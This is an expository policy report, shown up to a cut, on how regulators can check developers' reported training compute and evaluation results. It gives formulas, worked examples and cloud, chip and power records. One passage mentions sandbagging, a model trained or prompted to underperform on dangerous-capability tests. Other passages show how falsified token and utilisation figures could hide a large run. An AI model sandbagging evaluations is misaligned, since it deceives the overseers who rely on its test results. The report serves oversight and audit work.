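# Checking reported training compute and self-reported AI evaluation results

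## What developers report and what it means to verify it

Lawmakers in the European Union and California place extra duties on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Regulators use two kinds of number to decide which models those are and how closely to watch them. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and evaluation results record how the model did on tests of what it can do or tends to do. The company that trained the model reports both numbers and takes on the extra duties if they are high. Verification means finding out whether anyone outside the company has good reason to believe the numbers.

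### Training compute and evaluations

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, a very large set of numerical values. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. A single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. People easily confuse it with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

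*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP at that speed would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. Real training runs achieve only 20 to 60% of a chip's peak speed (the utilisation), so they need roughly two to five times as much chip time. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These estimates cover only chip rental for the final large run, at a rate they call rather optimistic, and exclude staff and experiments.

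An evaluation is any test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score. The well-known Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In a less structured evaluation, a tester might spend days finding out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, then write up the result in prose. Both kinds of result depend on the model, the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and retries the tester puts around the model) and elicitation (the tester's effort to bring out the model's full ability). So a score describes how a model performed in one particular set-up, unlike a compute figure, which describes how the model was made.

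Lawmakers have reasons to attach duties to either number. The case for compute starts with scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to make fewer prediction errors when trained with more compute. Compute is also easy to calculate, rises with the developer's budget, and can be estimated before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

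Evaluations come closer than compute to measuring what regulators worry about. But nobody can test a model before it exists, testing takes time and expertise, and a model may fail a task only because the tester used it poorly. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute first to pick out models for scrutiny, then using evaluations to decide what safeguards those models need. This only works if the reported compute and evaluation results are both roughly accurate.

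### Who must report what

The EU AI Act uses both training compute and evaluation results to classify general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, such a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators may judge those capabilities using indicators and benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

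The European Commission's text of *Article 52* then requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In the same filing, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk, and it keeps a public list of such models.

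The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models, whether above or below the threshold, to keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the items in Annex XI of the Act that matter most for checking compute: the computational resources used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Article 53 also empowers the Commission to set measurement methods that would make documentation "comparable and verifiable". The provision granting that power refers in particular to the compute and energy items and does not mention test scores.

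California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The largest developers above it must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. In both the EU and California, each developer determines for itself whether it exceeds the threshold.

Developers publish evaluation results mainly in system cards, which accompany new models. In the EU, developers that have signed a voluntary code of practice also send results to the AI Office in model reports. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission. Companies also commit, in safety frameworks such as responsible scaling policies, to base their security and safeguards on the capabilities their models show in these evaluations. A company can therefore avoid an expensive precaution if its model scores low on the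 company's own test.

### Four questions inside one word

Someone who proposes to "verify" one of these numbers may be asking any of four questions, and a check that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

Whether a reported compute figure is accurate depends partly on what the law counts. Recital 111 of the Act includes pre-training (the main training run), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to it. That was a fair description of most models in 2024, but a year later Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training. Suppose a developer of a model built that way reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line, but counts only pre-training. The total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, over the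 line. A test score is accurate if someone else who ran the same test on the same model would get about the same result. Small changes in prompt wording or context can change a benchmark score, so anyone checking it needs to know the harness as well as the score.

A developer can report one training run accurately and leave another undeclared. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from under-reporting, because a developer that declares nothing escapes every duty and leaves the regulator no figure to examine. The regulator has to look instead for companies that own or rent enough chips, which is possible because a run of this size can occupy tens of thousands of chips and shows up in bills and power use. An undeclared evaluation is harder to find, because if a developer ran a test five times and published one result, the other four may exist only in its own logs.

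The released model may also differ from the one tested, since developers keep training and adjusting a model after they test it. Erben and colleagues list this mismatch among the weaknesses of rules based on benchmarks. It is less of a problem for compute, because further training can only add to a model's cumulative total, and a correct figure for an earlier version is therefore a minimum for the later one. Further changes can raise or lower an evaluation score, and a version with its refusals removed may do things that the tested version would not.

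The hardest question is whether a verifier can tell honest error from deceit. Erben and colleagues point out that the two standard ways of estimating compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's design and data, can differ by up to a factor of two without anyone cheating. For a single run, one method might give 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.6 × 10^25. A developer that submitted the lower estimate would stay out of the regime without inventing anything. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of a breach only if it exceeded roughly a factor of ten.

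Evaluation results can be similarly ambiguous. A poor result on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester did not try very hard, or that someone trained or prompted the model to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. All three can produce the same reported result in a system card, and telling them apart usually requires internal records or an employee willing to talk. The Commission can sometimes act without knowing the reason. It may designate a model whose developer did not notify it, whatever the explanation, and fault matters mainly for penalties.

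### What "externally verifiable" amounts to

Supporters of compute thresholds count verifiability among their main advantages. Heim and Koessler call training compute "externally verifiable", and their argument relies on the compute provider, the company that owns or rents out the data centre where training takes place. This company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it could confirm a training compute figure without looking at the model's design or data. Checking a claim about capabilities, however, may require access to details that the developer guards closely. Erben and colleagues repeat the verifiability claim in their summary, but say only that compute providers can "potentially" verify usage. Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so the later one does not independently support the earlier.

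The body of the Joint Research Centre study is more cautious than its summary. A regulator can check a developer's figures against each other, but they all come from the developer, and Erben and colleagues concede that this check will not detect fraud. Records from compute providers would be better evidence. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, the regulator's legal authority to demand such records is unclear, and a developer may own its data centre or belong to the same company as its compute provider. A developer could also try to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers. Chips that log their own training work in a form regulators can trust would solve much of this problem, but the technology is not available yet.

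Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU AI Act, the 2023 US executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the UK's voluntary arrangements. According to Ansari, all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of confirming a figure, finding undisclosed runs, or detecting that a developer has stayed under the threshold by splitting its training across reporting boundaries.

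That conclusion applies mainly to the EU. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. The British arrangement, as Ansari describes it, consists of evaluations that developers agree to, so it has little to do with compute figures. He does not review California. His paper is dated April 2026, four months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now request information and access to a model for evaluations. It also describes technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice", and its account of the new powers mentions no independent measurement of compute. On the evidence so far, Ansari's description of the EU still holds.

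Heim and Koessler describe what an outsider with the right records and legal powers could check, while Ansari describes what regulators actually check. In a policy paper, "externally verifiable" is best read in Heim and Koessler's sense.

Once a developer sells access to a model, any customer can run a public benchmark on it, but nobody is going to repeat a training run costing tens of millions of dollars to count the operations. The main advantage of checking compute is that a compute provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model, which keeps the model confidential. For this, a regulator needs a provider that is separate from the developer and either willing or obliged to answer.

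### Which way a false number would lean

A regulator that cannot check everything should at least know which way developers have reason to misreport. A developer that wants to avoid a legal trigger benefits from reporting low training compute and low evaluation scores. Below the EU threshold, it avoids duties to evaluate its model for systemic risks, mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the parameters public, it is also exempt from keeping technical documentation, but it loses this exemption if the model is classed as posing systemic risk. A developer selling a model wants high scores, and often the same developer also wants to avoid the legal trigger.

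Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot reduce its training compute without getting a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark with little loss of real ability. This is true of the compute a developer uses, but not of the compute it reports, because it can understate that figure without changing the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises the possibility that companies will find "creative ways" to account for their compute, and the lack of an agreed standard for measuring it makes this easier.

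How much a developer can gain by understating its compute depends on how close it is to the threshold. A company whose run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to understate it twentyfold to escape the EU threshold, which would be hard to explain as rounding. A company near 10^25 may need only a favourable reading of what counts as training. It is hard to say how many companies are in that position. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

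The incentive to underreport compute could reverse if lawmakers changed how the threshold is set. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold that moves with the field, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run, and warn that leading laboratories might then disclose information strategically. A laboratory that overstated its largest run would raise the threshold for everyone, including for its own smaller models.

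The largest developers are far above any current compute threshold, so they are probably more tempted to misreport evaluation results than compute. They want high programming scores for the product announcement and low hacking scores for the safety assessment, but the two draw on many of the same skills. A model that is good at finding flaws in a customer's software will tend to be good at finding them in an attacker's target. When a developer reports strong programming results and weak hacking results, the regulator should ask how much elicitation went into each.

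## Checking a compute figure from the developer's own documents

A regulator who receives a compute figure can start by recalculating it. This requires the numbers that went into the total and the documents behind them, but no access to the model or the data centre. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two widely used formulas for the calculation. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

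### The two formulas

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

C = N·L·H·U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an unnamed language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

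The architecture-based estimate starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6·P·D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

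The Commission offers this formula as an approximation for some large dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For those, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

D also needs care, because it is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer that used the size of its dataset instead would understate its compute by a factor of 164, and its dataset records would appear to support the wrong figure.

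The table matches each input to a document, largely following the records that Erben and colleagues recommend developers keep.

| Input | Meaning | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | Cluster specification for each phase of training |
| L | Running time in seconds | Job logs with start and end times |
| H | Peak speed of one chip | Manufacturer's datasheet, at the number format the developer used |
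| U | Share of peak speed achieved | Utilisation logs covering the whole run |
| P | Parameters (active ones, for a mixture of experts) | Architecture specification, including which parameters each token activates |
| D | Tokens processed | Training data statistics for each phase, including repeats and text lengths |

A regulator that asked for every record would get more than it could review. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half an hour. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. But averages are easier to fake than logs, so a regulator that accepts them should keep the right to request a sample of the raw records.

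Documents from before the run are also useful. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has settled its configuration and committed its chips between a few days and two weeks before pre-training starts. By then it will have forecast its utilisation and running time to budget for them. Because the developer made these forecasts for its own planning, they are better evidence than forecasts it wrote for the regulator.

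### Comparing the two estimates

The Commission lets developers use either formula, or any other method. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both estimates so that the regulator can compare them, a comparison they call a concordance check. This makes compute harder to understate because the two formulas share no inputs, so a developer that leaves out half its tokens must also account for half its chip time.

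Honest estimates do not match exactly, so the regulator needs to know how large a gap is normal. Erben and colleagues looked at 23 models in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, all from developers that had disclosed enough to calculate both figures. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so an honest gap could slightly exceed the usual maximum of two. These developers were willing to publish their details, and the spread could be quite different among developers with something to hide.

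Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product, to decide whether a model is over the threshold. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.6 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.13 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25. But their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose between the two means.

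The larger problem is that Erben and colleagues would tolerate a tenfold gap between the two estimates. Suppose a run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer reports the architecture-based estimate honestly but cuts the hardware-based estimate to 3.3 × 10^24. The gap is about ninefold, which passes, and the geometric mean is just under the 10^25 threshold. So a developer could hide a model at three times the threshold by falsifying one of the two estimates. It would be better for the regulator to start asking questions when the estimates differ by a factor of two, and to stop believing the developer's answers at a factor of ten.

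### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because it is dense and unusually well documented. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by multiplying 6 × parameters × training tokens, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens for the model's 405 billion parameters. This formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the text. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000. A detailed count that includes the omitted computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's result is only about 6% too low.

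The hardware-based estimate starts from the training time, usually quoted as 30.8 million H100-hours. Erben and colleagues say Meta used 16,384 H100s, so the run would have taken about 78 days with every chip working throughout. That is consistent with the two to four months they give for modern training runs. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 30.8 million hours gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

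The three figures lie within about 15% of each other, and all are around four times the EU threshold. But their agreement depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure. Utilisations of 20% and 60% are also within the normal range, and with the same chips and hours they would give 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Utilisation causes a subtler problem as well. Developers usually measure it as model FLOP utilisation. They divide the number of tokens per second that the cluster processed by the number it could have processed for that model at peak speed. To calculate the theoretical number they need the model's parameter count, so written out in full the measure is:

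U = 6·P·D ÷ (N·L·H)

When a developer puts this U into the hardware formula, the chips, hours and peak speed cancel, leaving 6·P·D. The regulator is then comparing 6·P·D with itself, so the two estimates will agree exactly whatever the developer has claimed about its chips.

The regulator can ignore the reported utilisation, calculate the value implied by the other documents, and check whether it is plausible. For Llama 3.1 405B, the implied utilisation is about 35%, within the usual range of 20 to 60%. If Meta had reported only a quarter of its tokens, the implied utilisation would have been 9%, and Meta would have had to explain why it used expensive chips so inefficiently. If it had reported only a third of its chip time, the implied utilisation would have been an impossible 104%.

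A regulator that asks for utilisation should specify whether it means the percentage of peak speed a run reaches or the percentage of time the chips are busy. The Commission asks for average "GPU utilisation" as a percentage (a GPU is the type of chip most developers train on). In monitoring software, that phrase often means the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% in a run that reaches only 40% of peak speed.

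### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak speed

DeepSeek-V3 is harder to check because it is a mixture-of-experts model and because of the number format DeepSeek used. The figures usually quoted are 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token; 14.8 trillion training tokens; and about 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. On the 2,048 chips that Erben and colleagues report, the pre-training would take about 54 days.

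For DeepSeek-V3, 6·P·D gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P counts only the active parameters, which is a third of the EU threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which is right for the dense models its formula covers. Applying that definition to DeepSeek-V3 would count all 671 billion parameters and give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and six times the threshold.

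The hardware-based estimate depends on H, the chip's peak speed, which varies with the number format used. Halving the length of the format roughly doubles the number of operations the chip can do per second. Many developers train in 16-bit formats such as BF16, but DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format. If the H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100, it can do 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and about twice as many in FP8. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the same chips and hours give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP using the BF16 speed and 7.6 × 10^24 using the FP8 speed.

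The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its number format, so using shorter formats does not lower a developer's total. But its definition of H does not specify a format, and its H100 example uses the 16-bit speed. Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed for the format the developer trained in. If a chip ran several formats at once and nobody can separate them, they would use the peak speed for the shortest format and accept that the result may be too high.

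However, the choice of peak speed doesn't change the number of operations the chips performed, so U and H must refer to the same peak. The run's implied utilisation is about 35% of the BF16 peak or 17% of the FP8 peak, and either percentage gives 3.3 × 10^24 when combined with its own peak. Combining the 17% with the BF16 speed would give 1.6 × 10^24, about half the correct figure. This mistake would be easy to make, by accident or on purpose. The checker should ask which peak the percentage refers to, and should expect utilisation for FP8 runs to be near or below the bottom of the usual range.

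Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simpler operations. For one such design, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16, which would shrink a reported figure about 38-fold. They derive this from the energy the design saves. But a design can save energy without doing fewer operations, so a regulator should ask for a count of operations before accepting such a reduction.

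### What the 30% margin does near the threshold

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The allowance exists partly because developers make some estimates before training ends, when nobody knows the final total. Developers are also expected to write down their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

A 30% margin makes no difference for a model far from the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it can leave open whether a model close to the threshold is over it. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is in effect saying that the true figure lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the threshold. The same uncertainty applies to any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 (the threshold divided by 1.3) and 10^25. A developer could also honestly report 1.4 × 10^25 for a model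 that really took 9.8 × 10^24, which is under the threshold.

The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities based on the compute its developer actually used. So a developer could follow the guidelines in good faith, report 8 × 10^24, and still have a model that the law presumes to be in the higher category.

If the two formulas differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, the gap between them is also wider than the 30% margin, and a developer that has tried only one has little basis for claiming to be within that margin. A developer that calculates both and takes their geometric mean has a better basis, because two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 are each within about 20% of their geometric mean.

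The regulator should therefore make a second request for documents when a reported figure falls between 7.7 × 10^24 and about 1.4 × 10^25. If it has only one of the two estimates, it should ask for the other. It should also ask for a new calculation from the logs once training ends, because the chips, hours and tokens are known by then and most of the original justification for the margin no longer applies.

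It is hard to guess how many models will fall in that band. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would move the band up tenfold but not change its proportional width.

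### Deciding which compute belongs to the model

The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees on which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its more specific rules make checking harder, because many depend on why a developer ran a computation and how it used the results.

The Commission wants developers who train on private synthetic data, which is data generated by a model, to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 would count the compute for all 100.

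Generating synthetic training data can take a large share of the total compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples, keeps 10, and uses each kept sample once to train a model the same size as the one that generated them. Generating the 100 samples then takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10. A developer that counted only the training would leave out about 77% of this compute. The finished dataset would contain no trace of the 90 discarded samples, so the regulator would need the generation logs to count them.

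In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts can take far more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11. An estimate that covered only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but developers of language models have begun to use similar methods.

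The Commission also lists work that developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards
- training the parent models used in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another
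- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

There are sensible reasons for these exemptions. For instance, publicly accessible synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But a developer with an expensive private dataset could remove its cost from the total by publishing it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that a developer could similarly release a partly trained model openly, then build on it as if it were a free resource. The paper suggests still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

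The distillation exemption can leave out even more compute. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's reported direct development costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which they say V3 was distilled. Under the Commission's rules, a developer could likewise leave the training of the teacher model out of its compute total. Compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data would still count, because that is synthetic data generation. The checker therefore has to separate the compute that trained the teacher from the compute that generated data for the new model, and count only the latter.

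Experts disagree about what should count toward the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors can hardly tell which model wrote a given text, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act includes it. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. When a developer builds a mixture of experts out of existing models, they would by default count only the largest one. Ten existing models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the Commission's rule for combining existing weights would add them up to 3 × 10^25. Two people could therefore get figures that differ tenfold from the same documents without either making an arithmetic error.

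Casper and colleagues would instead count almost all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for abandoned branches and teacher models. They would exempt only work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often difficult to separate from training that improves capabilities. Counting nearly everything would close many loopholes, but someone would have to divide the compute used for a company's general research among its models. Casper and colleagues accept that some of those decisions will always be ambiguous. They would require developers to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can examine.

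That seems the right thing to ask for under any set of rules, because it is harder to check what compute was used for than to check the arithmetic. For example, a cluster might perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over six months, of which the developer attributes 9 × 10^24 to the model and 3 × 10^24 to a failed experiment. Nobody disputes the total, but if the developer started its final model from the parameters that the "failed" experiment produced, the experiment's compute counts too and the model is over the threshold. A job log would not reveal this, because it records that the chips were running but not what happened to the output.

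Erben and colleagues explain that the hardware-based estimate captures everything that ran on the developer's own chips but cannot separate one technique from another. The architecture-based estimate can assign each operation to a technique, but only for the operations the developer lists. A regulator can use the hardware total as a ceiling and make the developer account for any compute it leaves out of its figure. For every large job the developer wants to exclude, the regulator should ask which saved copy of the parameters the job started from, what it produced, and which later jobs used the results.

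### What a consistent set of documents can hide

Of the six inputs, only the peak speed comes from someone other than the developer, and the developer still has to say which number format applies. A developer willing to lie about the other five can make all the figures agree.

A developer could hide a run above the EU threshold by misreporting only its token count and utilisation. Suppose it trains a model with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at a utilisation of 60%. It reports its chips and running time truthfully but gives a third of the real token count and a utilisation of 20%. The formula based on tokens and the one based on chip time then both give about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and the implied utilisation is low but within the usual range. If the real utilisation were a more typical 40%, the same method could hide a run of up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that also falsified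 its chip time could hide a run of any size, at least on paper.

Erben and colleagues conclude that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to access the hardware. Without that access, the comparison mainly helps catch mistakes, mismatched inputs and interpretations of the rules that favor the developer. Near the threshold, these problems may be more common than outright fraud.

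The documents also commit the developer to details. A total of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is almost impossible to test on its own, but an investigator can compare a statement that 16,000 H100s ran for 78 days at a particular site with a cloud invoice or an electricity bill.

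## Checking compute against cloud, chip, power and cost records

A large training run shows up in other companies' records. A cloud firm bills for the use of chips, a manufacturer sells them, and a utility supplies the electricity. None of these companies counts the operations in a run, so the regulator has to work out what a run of a given size should look like in each record, then check whether the developer's account is consistent with the records.

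### The footprint of a 10^25 FLOP run

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would need about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, since each chip would perform about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in 29 days. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $14 million.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, did the same calculation for a run ten times larger. At the same utilisation, 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s. Assuming a price of $5 an hour per H100, they put the cost at $350 million or more.

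A bigger cluster finishes the same run sooner. The table is based on an assumed power draw of 700 watts per H100, the figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3,250 | 90 days | 2.3 MW |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 7 MW |
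| 100,000 | 3 days | 70 MW |
| 350,000 | 20 hours | 245 MW |

The last row shows a real company's holding. Erben and colleagues note that Meta publicly announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s, enough to reach the EU threshold in less than a day if all were used to train one model.

A run at the threshold takes up a developer's whole cluster for a month if it has 10,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, the run takes three days and could fit between two other jobs. The regulator therefore learns very little about any one run from knowing that a company owns a large cluster. It needs records of the individual jobs the chips ran.

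### Cloud billing and cluster records

Among outsiders, the cloud provider can see those workloads best. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what a provider can observe about a customer's work and how easily the customer could disguise it. The table gives the main items.

| What the provider can observe | What it indicates | How hard it is to disguise |
|---|---|---|
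| Chips and networking ordered | Whether the customer could train a large model | Very hard or impossible |
| Hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Possible, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Data traffic between and within servers | Whether many chips are working on one job | Possible, perhaps at a substantial cost in efficiency |
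| Activity of chip cores and memory | Training (steady) or serving users (usually variable) | Possible, perhaps at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Operation counts for each number format | The number of operations performed | Possible, perhaps at a moderate cost in efficiency |
| Training settings and dataset | What the customer trained and how | Unclear, and the provider needs the customer's consent to look |

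Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Some also collect power, traffic and activity data to keep their clusters running well. They rarely collect operation counts for individual customers, and they normally promise not to look at customers' code or data.

An invoice confirms the number of chips and the running time, but not utilisation. A developer could therefore still hide a run above the threshold, as in the earlier example, by misreporting only its utilisation and token count. To detect this, the provider would need to measure utilisation. Power draw would help, although Heim and colleagues point out that it doesn't rise in proportion to performance, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

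Invoices are still a good first filter. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about 4.7 million H100-hours at 60% utilisation, the top of the normal range, and 14 million at 20%. A customer that bought fewer than 4.7 million hours in total almost certainly stayed below 10^25 FLOP, though training in an 8-bit format could roughly halve the hours needed. A customer that put more than 14 million hours into one training job almost certainly exceeded it. Between those two figures, whether a run crossed 10^25 FLOP depends on utilisation.

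Heim and Egan propose that providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Assuming 40% utilisation, the warnings for the EU threshold would come at about 3.5 million and 5.6 million H100-hours.

The provider also has to tell training apart from other work, and Heim and Egan describe several signs it can use. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed inside one cluster, with little traffic leaving it. When a developer serves a model to users, the cluster sends a constant stream of output to many internet addresses, and activity tends to dip at night.

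Software can look for such patterns automatically. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 workloads. They doubt that this would be good enough in practice, partly because the researchers behind the classifiers had mostly created the workloads themselves. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, of which only five were reportable, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the regulator would receive about 50 false alarms. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

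In newer training methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, the model spends much of its time producing text, so the chips may behave much as they do when serving users. A classifier designed to recognise the steady pattern of pre-training could misclassify this compute, much of which counts towards the total under the Commission's rules. Cloud records are therefore most useful for checking pre-training, and they will become less complete as developers shift compute to later stages.

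### Chip sales and deliveries

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud invoice for them, but it bought them from a seller. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and the rest through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, but many small resellers around the world.

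US exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. Several US agencies can see these filings, but the government does not publish them. The EU's AI Office would presumably need American cooperation, or the sellers' consent, to use them.

Sales records can test a developer's claim about how many chips it has. Under the proposed treaty, authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors and compare them with the clusters owners had declared. If a company declared 5,000 chips but had received 50,000, it would have to say where the other 45,000 were.

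But the records have large gaps. Rented chips appear under the cloud firm's name. Export filings show the total a company has received over time, which may differ from what is at a particular site today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the general US record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs.

People can also fake the evidence. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already left. A developer hiding a training run has an easier job because it only needs to conceal what its chips computed, not where they are.

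### Electricity, satellite images and permits

The 7 million chip-hours in the example would use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the chips alone. If servers, networking and cooling doubled that, a site with 10,000 chips would draw about 14 MW for a month. The 10,000 H100s alone would use 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day, while Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 a day.

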